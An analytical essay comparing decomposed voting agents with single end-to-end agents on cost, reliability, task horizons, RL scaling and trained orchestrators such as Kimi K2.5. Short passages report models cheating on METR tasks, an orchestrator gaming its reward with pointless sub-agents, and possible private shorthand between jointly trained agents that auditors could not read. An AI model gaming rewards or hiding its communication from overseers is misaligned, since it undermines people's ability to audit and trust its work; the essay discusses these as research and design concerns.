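Decomposition loses least from delay in overnight work, where the developer can also use batch processing, which is cheaper because the provider chooses when to run the calls. Serial depth limits how much of a task suits batching. Suppose the batch price is half the normal price and each batch comes back within an hour. The 270 independent ledger lines could go in one batch and the 30 dependent ones could run at normal speed and price, which would cut the bill by 45%. If the dependent lines also went through batches, the ledger could take 31 hours. A single call for the whole ledger would get the full discount, while an agent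 that takes one line per turn could hardly use batches.

Faster inference reduces the time spent on steps that must wait for one another, but it usually costs more. For example, if ten times the speed cost five times as much, the million-step run would take 6.5 days instead of 65 and cost $17,500 instead of $3,500. That would be worthwhile if each day saved were worth more than about $240. The developer could also pay the higher price only for the first vote on each step and run the other two at normal speed as checks, which would reduce the total cost to about $8,200. The checks would then run about ten steps behind, so each wrong first answer would mean repeating about ten steps.

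## Falling prices, longer task horizons, and which side they favour

Language models have quickly become cheaper, which helps both approaches. A decomposed system that takes ten samples per step may be too expensive today but affordable in two years. Single agents are also getting cheaper, and they can now finish much longer tasks.

### A price cut that both designs share

Suppose a run of the split system generates *α* times as many tokens as a run of the single agent, at a price ratio of *r*, so that it costs *αr* times as much. The single agent succeeds in a share *q*₁ of its runs and the split system in a share *q*₂. If a reliable check catches every failure and the system then tries again, the split system's cost per solved task, relative to the single agent's, is

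*αr* · *q*₁/*q*₂.

An equal percentage price cut across all models doesn't change which system is cheaper per solved task. Suppose the single agent costs $10 per run and succeeds half the time, while the split system costs $30 per run and succeeds 95% of the time. The costs per solved task are $20 and $31.58. If every model becomes ten times cheaper, they fall to $2 and $3.16, and the split system still costs 58% more. Cheap inference makes heavy sampling affordable, but it also lets the single agent think longer or start over more often.

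The difference in dollars does shrink, from $11.58 to $1.16 per task, so a developer who wants voting for another reason, such as easier auditing, can more easily afford it. Where the split system is cheaper, the same fall in prices shrinks the saving, while the engineering work of dividing up the task costs as much as before.

Falling token prices don't cancel out of the comparison when humans review the work. Suppose a bookkeeper has to check every finished ledger, at $20 a time, and always spots a bad one. The single agent then costs $60 per solved task and the split system $52.63. After a tenfold fall in token prices, they cost $42 and $24.21. The split system's advantage grows from 12% to 42%, because review now makes up most of the bill and the less reliable single agent needs more reviews per solved task. This is the best argument that cheap inference favours voting. It holds only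 if the savings aren't used to make the single agent more reliable, for instance by running it three times on each ledger and submitting the result only when all three agree.

### Which prices are falling

Falling prices can also change *r* if they fall at different rates for small and large models. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined price records from April 2024 to November 2025 with counts of the tokens models used on three benchmarks. Among models that offered the best score for their price, the cost of reaching a given score fell about 5-fold a year on graduate-level science questions and 12-fold on competition mathematics. The estimate for software repairs was also about 5-fold, but it rests on 13 data points and is compatible with no fall.

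These rates are much lower than an earlier estimate from the research organisation Epoch AI, which found that the price of tokens of a given quality fell 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for the gap. They priced whole benchmark runs, which include the extra tokens that newer reasoning models generate per question. Their data also start later, after what may have been an unusually steep early decline, and cover far more models. The price of a whole run is the better guide here, because voting and long reasoning both increase the number of tokens used.

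Over the same period, running the best available model became more expensive, by a factor of 3 to 18 a year depending on the benchmark. The two trends are compatible because the newest models are larger and reason at greater length. Better hardware, which should help both designs about equally, lowers prices by a factor of only about 1.4 a year. Most of the remaining fall in price comes from better algorithms and competition, which may affect small and large models differently.

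The price of high performance seems to have fallen faster than the price of low performance. On the science questions, the price of the highest tier fell 31-fold a year, and that of the lowest tier only 1.7-fold. This trend weakens the cost advantage of microagents on tasks of fixed difficulty. If Opus-level work became 31 times cheaper in a year and Haiku-level work 1.7 times cheaper, the fortyfold price gap between Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 would shrink to about twofold. A split system that generates six times as many tokens as the single agent would go from costing 15% as much to costing 2.7 times as much. These rates can't last, because the two prices would meet after about 15 months, and easier work can't stay more expensive than harder work when the same model can do both. The direction of the trend matters more than the exact figures, because the rates come from older models and a different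 pair of performance levels.

The gap won't close for a developer who always buys the newest model, because each new frontier model restores it. The steps of a decomposed task don't get harder over time, so a developer can run them on whichever model handles them most cheaply. But cheaper models will eventually be able to do a whole task of fixed difficulty too. Microagents therefore have a price advantage on a particular task from when small models can do its steps until a similarly cheap model can do all of it.

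### Fewer errors on both sides

As models become more accurate, small ones need fewer votes and large ones need fewer reruns. Suppose both kinds cut their error rate tenfold on a task of 10,000 dependent steps with a reliable final check.

| | Error rate per step | Computation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, voting to a 95% target | 1% → 0.1% | 3.1 → 2.0 calls per step |
| Strong model, rerunning the whole task | 0.01% → 0.001% | 2.7 → 1.1 runs |

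The improvement saves the split system about 35% and the single agent about 59%. At 100,000 steps, it saves the split system 26% and reduces the number of runs the single agent needs from an impractical 22,000 to 2.7. Voting already removes most independent errors, so the split system gains less from a model that makes fewer of them. Small models that are still bad at a step are the exception, because the number of votes they need falls steeply as they improve.

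### How long a task one agent can finish

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives 50% and 80% horizons for software tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file as of October 2026.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
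| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

In January, METR (2026) estimated that task horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, which is about seventeenfold growth a year. Its current fit, which starts in 2023 and includes a correction made in March, gives a doubling time of 129 days (range 104 to 158), or about sevenfold growth a year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, writes that her January forecast was much too conservative. She had expected the longest 50% horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March METR had put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours.

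The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable because only five of its 228 tasks are that long, and the range for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. Estimates can also depend heavily on how METR treats cheating. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considers none of these figures robust.

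METR released new measurements in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

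Longer horizons reduce the need to split tasks into small steps, because a single agent can handle longer tasks before it fails too often. With a reliable check and equal prices, voting becomes cheaper than rerunning the single agent at roughly the task length where that agent succeeds half the time, which is its 50% horizon. If that horizon grows sevenfold in a year, so does the length above which voting is cheaper. A 40-hour project is more than three times Opus 4.6's horizon, but would be less than half the horizon of a model one year further along the trend.

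METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people or model calls could do them in parallel. Work that divides easily into independent parts like this doesn't need a long horizon. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. The horizon therefore measures progress on the kind of work that is hardest to give to microagents.

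### What a 50% horizon hides

The half-life formula for an agent's success rate assumes that the risk of failure per hour is constant, but it is only one of a family of curves. If *H* is the 50% horizon, they give the chance of completing a task of length *t* as

2^(−(*t*/*H*)^*κ*).

Setting *κ* to 1 gives constant risk. When *κ* is below 1, the risk is highest at the beginning and then declines, which statisticians call a Weibull curve with a falling hazard. Solving for the length at which the success rate is *q* gives

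*t* = *H* · (−log₂ *q*)^(1/*κ*).

At 99% reliability, −log₂ *q* is 0.0145. With a 16-hour horizon and constant risk, *t* is 960 minutes times 0.0145, or about 14 minutes. But constant risk also implies an 80% horizon of 5.2 hours, and METR's estimate for Mythos Preview is 3.1 hours. Matching both 16 hours at 50% and 3.1 hours at 80% requires a *κ* of 0.69, which lowers the 99% horizon to about 2 minutes. METR fits a logistic curve, in which the odds of success fall by a fixed factor each time the task doubles in length. A logistic curve through the same two points gives a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes.

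| Success rate | Constant risk | Logistic | Weibull, *κ* = 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 3.1 hours | 3.1 hours |
| 95% | 71 minutes | 29 minutes | 22 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

All the 99% figures are rough extrapolations. METR gives 16 hours only as a lower bound, and its range for the 80% horizon is 1.6 to 6.7 hours. Across that range, the Weibull estimate at 99% runs from about ten seconds to 37 minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

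Human time may also be a poor measure of difficulty on tasks this short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted METR's data without assuming that difficulty for a model rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and those that take about 30. A model that is 99% reliable on two-minute tasks might therefore be nearly as reliable on many 14-minute ones, so the choice between these two estimates matters less than it seems.

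Even so, the evidence suggests that the risk isn't constant. A constant risk would make the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon, but for the models in METR's data the fraction is between a quarter and a tenth. A longer 50% horizon also doesn't guarantee better reliability. Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon, although the ranges overlap.

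The curve may fall early and then flatten because tasks differ in difficulty for the agent, rather than because agents become safer as a run goes on. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A mixture like this produces the same shape even if the risk within each run never declines. For the ledger, the average 99% horizon matters less than whether the agent succeeds at the task always, sometimes or never. If it always succeeds, neither votes nor reruns are necessary, and if it always fails, rerunning it won't help.

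METR expects horizons at higher reliability levels to grow about as fast as the ones it measures. If they double every 129 days, a 99% horizon of 14 minutes would reach an eight-hour working day in a little under two years, and one of 2 minutes would take almost three. Splitting tasks or having humans check the work would therefore remain useful where high reliability is needed, long after single agents can usually finish the same tasks.

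Task horizons may be growing more slowly on real work. In its November update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If the typical task length is the middle of each band and the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, these figures imply that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven and a half months. A Weibull curve with a *κ* of 0.69 implies about five months. Both doubling times are longer than METR's 129 days.

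Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating METR's trend gives figures 41 and 33 times as high. Part of the gap arises because METR's human times are for skilled people who are new to the project, and an expert who knows it well may be up to ten times faster. The rest probably comes from real work being messier. Microagents can't easily exploit this weakness, because an ambiguous request is still ambiguous when divided into steps.

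### What retries and reviews cost

The curves also differ in how much repeated attempts cost. Suppose an agent makes 80 calls for each hour of human work, at 22 cents a call, and a reviewer paid $150 an hour checks every attempt. Each review takes a fifth of the time the task would take by hand. The table assumes a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

| Task length | Runs needed: constant risk, Weibull | Total cost: constant risk, Weibull | Cost of human work |
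|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 1.4, 1.5 | $540, $580 | $1,200 |
| 40 hours | 5.7, 3.7 | $10,800, $7,000 | $6,000 |
| 160 hours | 1,024, 30 | $7.8 million, $228,000 | $24,000 |

The agent is cheaper than the person on tasks of up to about 26 hours under constant risk, and up to about 33 hours under the Weibull curve. Free tokens would raise these limits only to 37 and 54 hours, because reviewing each failed attempt would still cost money. Doubling the agent's horizon would double both limits. For long tasks that people have to check, better reliability is therefore worth more than any further fall in price.

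Dividing the task into stages helps even more. If a person can review a 160-hour project in ten 16-hour stages, each stage takes two attempts on average, and the project costs about $15,200. This assumes that the stages can be judged separately and that the agent loses nothing between them. Dividing the project this way doesn't require microagents, since each stage is as long as a task the agent can complete half the time. The stages can get longer as the agent's horizon grows.

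If risk really does decline within a run, splitting a task without these reviews could make matters worse, because each fresh agent would have to pass through the dangerous early period. With a *κ* of 0.69, cutting a 16-hour task into ten unchecked pieces lowers the chance of success from 50% to 24%. This is a serious argument against long chains of unchecked agents, but only if the curve shows how risk changes within a single run. If the curve instead reflects a mixture of easy and hard tasks, starting fresh does not lower the chance of success. In Anchan and Sen's experiment, the failure rate per step rose with the length of the context, which suggests that starting fresh even helps on some tasks.

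Some work has no definite end, so a success rate is not very informative. A better measure for such work is the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and human experts would achieve the same improvement. The agent makes more progress per dollar than people below that budget and less above it. Finding this budget requires one curve of the agent's progress as spending rises and another of people's progress for the same money.

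A first test used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Interviews with two leading contributors suggested that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of skilled work, or roughly $2,500. Six long agent runs started from a record set in March 2026. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up when measured again. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, and the expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to about $3,000. These figures are preliminary, and the value of the contributors' time is especially uncertain.

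In these runs, extra spending brought less and less progress, so a buyer with a larger budget would have done better to hire people. Cheaper tokens would have changed little, because experiments on rented chips accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. A tenfold fall in token prices would have cut the total cost of those runs by at most 27%.

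## The bitter lesson argument against hand-built decomposition

Measurements of current models can't show which design will do better in ten years, so one argument relies on the history of AI research instead. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit more computation eventually outperform other methods by a large margin. His main reason is that computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers tend to work as if the amount available to them were fixed, which makes building in human knowledge look like the best way to improve. A few years later they have far more computation, and a simpler method overtakes the one built on that knowledge.

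Sutton's first example is chess. The program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. About 20 years later, Go programs that combined search with learning from self-play beat those built on human expertise. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed edge detectors. Each time, Sutton writes, the built-in knowledge helped at first and later held back progress.

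Applied to agents, the argument runs as follows:

1. Methods that exploit more computation eventually beat methods that encode human knowledge.
2. A hand-made decomposition encodes human knowledge.
3. Training on whole tasks keeps improving with more computation.
4. Agents trained end to end will therefore overtake decomposed ones.

Sutton's essay supplies only the first premise, and it is about the long run. He grants that human knowledge always helps in the short term, and a bookkeeper choosing software for next year cares mostly about the short term. Progress from cheaper hardware alone is also slow. If the price of computation falls by a factor of 1.4 a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate, a hundredfold improvement takes about 14 years, and anything faster has to come from bigger budgets or better algorithms. Chess and Go also had an advantage over most office work, because a program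 can play millions of games at almost no cost and the winner is always clear.

### What people put into a decomposition

MAKER's designers supplied the strategy, the definition of a step, the prompt and the answer format. The designer of a ledger system would supply the matching rule and decide which ledger entries each microagent receives. All of this is human knowledge in Sutton's sense.

Unlike hand-built decomposition, voting doesn't rely on human knowledge of the task. A developer can make it more reliable by taking more samples, without learning anything new about the task. Sutton names two methods that seem to scale without limit, learning and search. Voting resembles search in that both use computation to generate many candidates. But search also explores what follows from each candidate, as LEAD does when it plays eight moves ahead, whereas voting only counts how often each answer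 comes up.

Adding votes stops helping where samples share an error, and the cause is often in the part that people built. If the designer left the authorising document out of the prompt, more votes can't make up for its absence. This closely resembles the plateau that Sutton describes. The second premise therefore applies to the way a designer splits a task, but not to the computation that a decomposed system spends on each piece.

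A model can also work out how to split a problem itself, as in the multiplication experiment by Meyerson and colleagues. One type of agent proposes splits, a second votes on them, a third solves the smallest problems, and a fourth votes on candidate solutions. At each stage the system samples 2*k* − 1 candidates and picks the first to get *k* votes, or the one with the most votes if none gets *k*.

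The experiment fixed the depth at five levels of splitting in two, which can produce 32 small problems and 31 steps that combine results. With *k* = 3, that takes 155 proposed splits, 160 answers to small problems and 155 combined answers, or 470 samples for one multiplication, excluding votes. Nobody told the system how to multiply, and its accuracy rose with *k*, so it did turn extra computation into better results.

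People still chose the four roles, the rule that every problem splits in two, and the maximum depth. These choices are general enough that Sutton might accept them, since he recommends building in only methods for making discoveries, not the discoveries themselves. But the agents don't learn from their results, so they are no better at their thousandth multiplication than at their first. Meyerson and colleagues call the results preliminary and list what the method still lacks for open-ended work, including ways to handle an unknown number of steps and to compare plans that are worded differently.

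### One reward at the end of a long task

End-to-end training on long tasks takes a lot of compute because the reward usually comes only at the end. *Elastic Horizon* (2026), a paper on training agents over many turns, uses a common setup in which the agent receives 1 if the task succeeds and 0 otherwise. A run through the 300-line ledger might generate 30,000 tokens and receive a single 0, which doesn't show which line was wrong.

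Many training methods run several attempts at the same task and reinforce the better ones. If every attempt gets the same reward, there is nothing to compare. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026), which trains a model to direct other models, therefore drops every question on which eight sampled answers were all right or all wrong. If an agent succeeds with probability *q*, the chance that eight attempts include both a success and a failure is

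1 − *q*^8 − (1 − *q*)^8.

If an agent gets 99% of ledger lines right and never repairs a mistake, the chance that at least one of eight attempts gets the whole ledger right is 97% for 100 lines, 33% for 300 and 0.03% for 1,000. Training on the 1,000-line ledger would waste nearly all its computation until the agent had improved on shorter ones.

A decomposed system has an advantage here because a developer can reward each line separately, so the same run yields 300 rewards instead of one. But someone has to know the correct answer to every line, and rewards for single lines wouldn't teach an agent to open a file that nobody had told it to open.

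Task length may be less of an obstacle than this suggests. *Elastic Horizon* cites a 2023 study by Hilton and colleagues, which found that longer tasks change the coefficient of the scaling relationship but not its exponent. Longer tasks therefore multiply the computation needed, but each further increase in computation still brings the same proportional progress.

### How well reinforcement learning scales

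In October 2025, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who studies AI scaling, estimated how much computation these gains require. He used OpenAI's charts of how o1, its first reasoning model, scored on a mathematics competition. Letting the model think 100 times as long raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much computation for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% by training would take 10,000 times the computation. The chart for o1's successor, o3, fits this pattern, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% as training computation increased 10,000-fold.

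Ord concludes that, as a rule of thumb, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute improves performance about as much as a threefold increase in inference compute, which is spent when the model is used. Early gains required little extra compute because reinforcement learning was such a small part of total training. Once it uses as much compute as pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text, another tenfold increase makes the whole training run use 5.5 times as much compute. He thinks xAI had reached that point with Grok 4 and that other developers were probably not far behind.

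His rule doesn't by itself favour voting, because a developer pays for training once and for inference on every use. If a developer has spent $1 billion on reinforcement learning and expects to spend $10 billion serving the model, ten times the training would add $9 billion and three times the inference would add $20 billion, so more training is cheaper. For a company that spent $1 million training a model for its own ledgers and will spend $100,000 running it, the same increases would cost $9 million and $200,000, so more inference is cheaper. Ord's figures therefore support end-to-end training for widely used models and extra inference for specialised ones. That extra inference could equally go into votes or into longer thinking by a single agent, and his charts measure the latter.

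Critics of Ord's wider argument mostly disputed his claim that pre-training had also stalled. One pointed out that GPT-4.5 scored ten times as high as GPT-4 on a benchmark of software repairs. Ord replied that the practical improvement was smaller than in earlier generations. This dispute has limited bearing on the choice between the two designs, because better pre-training also improves the models that microagents run on, and only training on whole tasks specifically favours the end-to-end agent.

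Ord's estimate has its own weaknesses. It relies heavily on one company's charts, some with the numbers removed from the axis, and on maths problems that take minutes rather than days. METR's time horizons also show that models have kept improving since he made the estimate, but not how much of that improvement came from reinforcement learning.

More recent work fits formulas to the training curves. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares two. The simpler one adds a fixed amount to the score for every tenfold increase in computation. The other, from Khatri and colleagues, is an S-curve:

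*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*_mid/*C*)^*B*).

*R*₀ is the starting score, *A* the ceiling, *C*_mid the computation at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and *B* the steepness of the curve. Take a model that starts at 20% with a ceiling of 80% and a *B* of 0.5. It scores 50% at *C*_mid, 66% with ten times that computation, 75% with 100 times and 78% with 1,000 times. If this formula is right, the gains from training on whole tasks eventually level off, although *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* notes that the plateau usually lies far beyond the computation available to most training runs.

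Both formulas fit past data almost perfectly, but their forecasts are highly reliable only up to about one doubling of computation, and only for average scores in mathematics. A 10,000-fold increase is more than 13 doublings. The forecasts vary more on coding and planning, which are closer to what agents do. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning has no established equivalent of the laws that predict the results of pre-training. In its tests on the game Craftax, the best achievable performance didn't follow a single log-linear law throughout training. Craftax isn't a language-model task, but the result is another reason to doubt long extrapolations. Training on whole tasks has brought large gains, but nobody knows yet how far they will go.

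### A 2023 disagreement about readable steps

The same question came up in 2023 in the comments on alignment researcher Paul Christiano's post about sharing information on language models' capabilities. Christiano thought language models came closest to useful work when they reasoned in steps, used human tools and divided tasks in ways people could follow. He expected the gap between immediate answers, step-by-step reasoning and tool use to widen. He guessed that end-to-end optimisation would make at most a marginal difference.

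Oliver Habryka, who heads Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that supports AI safety work, disagreed. He distinguished good prompting from true decomposition, in which a separate process solves part of a problem and returns the result. He said he knew of no reasonably natural task where decomposition did better. He expected developers to train more on whole tasks and gain a lot from it, and he expected the models' written reasoning to reflect what they were doing less faithfully.

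Another commenter offered Voyager, a language-model agent that plays Minecraft, as a counterexample. Its designers removed parts of the surrounding software one at a time and found that those parts mattered. The commenter agreed that an agent trained end to end could be better, but expected that for many tasks someone would build a passable system by hand first, because training is expensive and extra inference is cheaper. The commenter thought the gap between the two approaches might mostly close once models became capable enough. Habryka suspected that outsiders built such elaborate systems largely because they couldn't train the models. He thought a company like OpenAI would use a lot of reinforcement learning and only light scaffolding.

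Habryka was right about training, since reinforcement learning made far more than a marginal difference to reasoning models and developers now apply it to whole tasks. Agents trained this way still write out their reasoning, call ordinary tools and instruct sub-agents in plain language, so Christiano was right about the form the results would take. He also thought there was a 50% chance that splitting a task into parts, with context hidden from each, would give an obvious improvement comparable to the one from step-by-step reasoning. That hasn't clearly happened, although this kind of decomposition has helped a great deal on a few tasks, such as the investors' records in the tests by Jwalapuram and colleagues.

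They also disagreed about whether the readable steps reflect the model's real reasoning. In a later exchange under the same post, Habryka pointed to odd passages in the reasoning of DeepSeek's models. Another commenter replied that current models are still poor at chaining several inferences without writing them down. This also matters for decomposed systems, because auditors who read the messages between agents need them to mean what they appear to mean.

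### What a better harness proves

The software around a model can still make a large difference. Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 60.6 as a single agent on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. The same model scored 74.9 with a harness that managed its context, according to its model card, *Kimi K2.5*. The harness used a crude method. It discarded the accumulated history, according to the test notes.

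This result, from one model on one benchmark, is evidence against the idea that capable models make harnesses irrelevant. It doesn't support microagents, because the harness managed one agent's context and didn't divide the task among narrow calls that vote. An agent with well-managed context can still plan the whole task, follow up on unexpected results and choose every action.

Some structure becomes less useful as models improve. Sinha and colleagues found that a clean prompt for every step matters less for models that reason before they answer, and sub-agents barely helped in accounting tests by Benchek and colleagues. Both results concern particular models and tasks, but they fit the pattern Sutton described, in which structure that people build in helps at first and later stops helping.

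The structure that developers still build by hand has also changed. *ArcticSwarm* (2026) describes a research system with an orchestrator and up to 16 sub-agents. The harness withholds the orchestrator's tool for sending its report until every task has ended and every agent is idle. When a sub-agent finishes a task, the harness can give it new instructions and tools to review other agents' work. These hand-written rules govern how the agents research and check each other, while the orchestrator decides which tasks a question requires. The rules are much less likely than a list of 300 steps to become obsolete when a better model arrives. The sub-agents also aren't microagents, because they keep their history from one role to the next.

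### Models trained to split their own work

If a developer trains a model to decide how to divide a task, the division no longer comes from human knowledge. Kimi K2.5 is the best-documented example. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes an agent swarm in which an orchestrator creates its own sub-agents, with no roles or workflow defined in advance. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) treats Kimi K2.5 as the only public industrial case in its sample that explicitly discloses training an orchestrator by reinforcement learning.

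Moonshot trains only the orchestrator. The sub-agents are fixed copies of earlier versions of the model, and the orchestrator receives their answers in the same way as results from a tool. Training everything together would make it hard to assign credit, because a task can succeed even though one sub-agent made a mistake, or fail even though most of them did well. The reward has three parts:

*r* = *λ*₁ · *r*_parallel + *λ*₂ · *r*_finish + *r*_perf.

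The last term rewards the quality of the final result. The first rewards creating sub-agents, because without it the orchestrator tended to end up doing everything itself, which Moonshot calls serial collapse. But an orchestrator can earn that reward by launching dozens of pointless sub-agents, so the middle term rewards sub-agents that finish their assignments. During training, Moonshot gradually reduces *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ to zero, which leaves only the reward for the final result.

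It also limits critical steps, which are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent at each stage. If the orchestrator takes one step and three sub-agents take 10, 12 and 40, the stage counts as 41 steps rather than 63. Adding a fourth sub-agent for new work doesn't lower the count, but splitting the 40-step job equally between two sub-agents lowers it to 21. The orchestrator therefore learns to shorten the longest branch.

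The model card, *Kimi K2.5*, also gives the swarm's scores on BrowseComp and on WideSearch, a benchmark that asks for long lists of items.

| Benchmark | One agent | One agent with context management | Agent swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | not reported | 79.0 |

On BrowseComp, context management alone raised a single agent's score by 14.3 points. The swarm scored 17.8 points higher than the plain agent, so splitting the work added only 3.5 points more.

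The gain in speed is larger. By Moonshot's own figures, the Kimi swarm needed between a third and a quarter as many critical steps as a single agent, or slightly fewer, to reach the same score on wide searches, and it finished up to 4.5 times as fast. These tasks divide easily into parallel searches. The figures don't include token counts, so we can't tell from them whether the swarm costs less per solved task.

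*SwarmBench* (2026), an independent test of models as orchestrators, suggests that training a model for parallel work doesn't guarantee that it will make the best use of it. Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once on average, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer, saved at least as much time relative to running the same work in sequence. Saving time depended on avoiding needless waiting and repeated work.

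The orchestrator can be smaller than the models it directs. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* trains a model with 4 billion parameters to assign work to models with 20 to 30 billion. The small model first learns to imitate 4,470 successful runs and is then trained on 3,742 maths questions, with up to 12 rounds per question and four parallel calls per round. A small model may therefore be able to learn how to divide up a task separately from how to do the work.

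These systems are better evidence for splitting tasks than for microagents. Moonshot's successor model, K2.6, can direct up to 300 sub-agents over 4,000 steps, according to Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*. If a run used both limits in full, each sub-agent would take about 13 steps on average, and the published training method doesn't have them vote on each step. The orchestrator learns to split up tasks through end-to-end training on the result of the whole task, so it is the kind of method Sutton argues will win.

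Even this success depended on some human design. Moonshot had to reward parallel work at first, and it built training tasks that a single agent could hardly finish within the limits. The swarm kept splitting tasks after the extra rewards had faded, which suggests that splitting was worthwhile under those conditions, but an agent with no limit on its steps might not have split them.

### Whether the pieces stay narrow

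The safety case for microagents depends on limiting what each call receives and can affect. Meyerson and colleagues also count on agents working independently and on models being too small to pose much danger. Training an orchestrator on whole tasks tends to weaken most of these properties.

Moonshot's reward doesn't favour narrow instructions. If the orchestrator gives a sub-agent the company's full payment history instead of one bank line and four possible matches, and accuracy rises by one point, training will reinforce that choice. The limit on critical steps won't discourage it, because the limit applies to the number of steps, not the amount of information each sub-agent receives. The orchestrator also has a broad view of the task and directs the other agents, the kind of role that massive decomposition is supposed to eliminate. The sub-agents are also large, since they come from a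 model with about a trillion parameters.

Freezing the sub-agents preserves some independence, since training can't teach them to cooperate with a particular orchestrator. But Moonshot freezes them to keep training stable, not for safety, and would have less reason to do so if it found a better way to assign credit. If developers trained all the agents together on the final result, they would reward any messages that improved it, including private shorthand that an auditor couldn't read. No one has measured how much of this shorthand such a swarm would develop. However, Moonshot has already had to guard against a simpler form of gaming, in which the orchestrator launches useless sub-agents to collect a reward.

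Training doesn't have to remove every limit. If the harness gives a sub-agent read access to one bank account and no way to send payments, the orchestrator can't learn to grant it more. Training also can't remove a cap on prompt length or a rule that a separate process must approve each transfer, provided that ordinary code enforces them and the agents can't change that code. A developer can let training decide how to split the task while keeping permissions fixed. But fixed permissions reduce performance when access to more information would improve results, so the developer has to decide whether the added safety is worth the loss.

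## Whether buyers choose decomposed agents of their own accord

A buyer who doesn't care how an agent works will still pay for a decomposed one if it prevents enough expensive mistakes. Suppose a single agent fails with probability *p*₁, and a decomposed system fails with probability *p*₂ but costs *C* more per task. If each failure costs the buyer *L*, the decomposed system is worth buying when

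(*p*₁ − *p*₂) · *L* > *C*.

If voting cuts failures on the 300-line ledger from 5% to 0.1% for an extra $10 per ledger, it prevents 4.9 failures in every 100 ledgers. That is worth the money only if a failure costs more than about $204 ($10/0.049). An error that takes a bookkeeper an hour to correct might cost less than that, while one that sends a large payment to the wrong supplier could cost thousands.

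The table shows how this threshold moves when one or two of the numbers change.

| Situation | Failures without and with voting | Extra cost | Voting pays if a failure costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5%, 0.1% | $10 | $204 |
| Samples share some errors | 5%, 0.7% | $10 | $233 |
| Better single agent | 1%, 0.1% | $10 | $1,111 |
| Tokens ten times cheaper | 5%, 0.1% | $1 | $20 |
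| Better agent and cheaper tokens | 1%, 0.1% | $1 | $111 |
| A reviewer already catches 90% of failures | 0.5%, 0.01% | $10 | $2,041 |

Shared errors make little difference to this buyer, because voting still removes most failures. Better single agents and existing human checks matter much more, because both leave fewer failures for voting to prevent.

Voting looks better as a replacement for human review than as an addition to it. If the reviewer in the last row charges $20 per ledger, replacing the review with voting saves $10 and cuts undetected failures from 0.5% to 0.1%. But the buyer needs good evidence for that lower rate. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than 0.1%, someone would have to check about 3,000 ledgers and find no failures.

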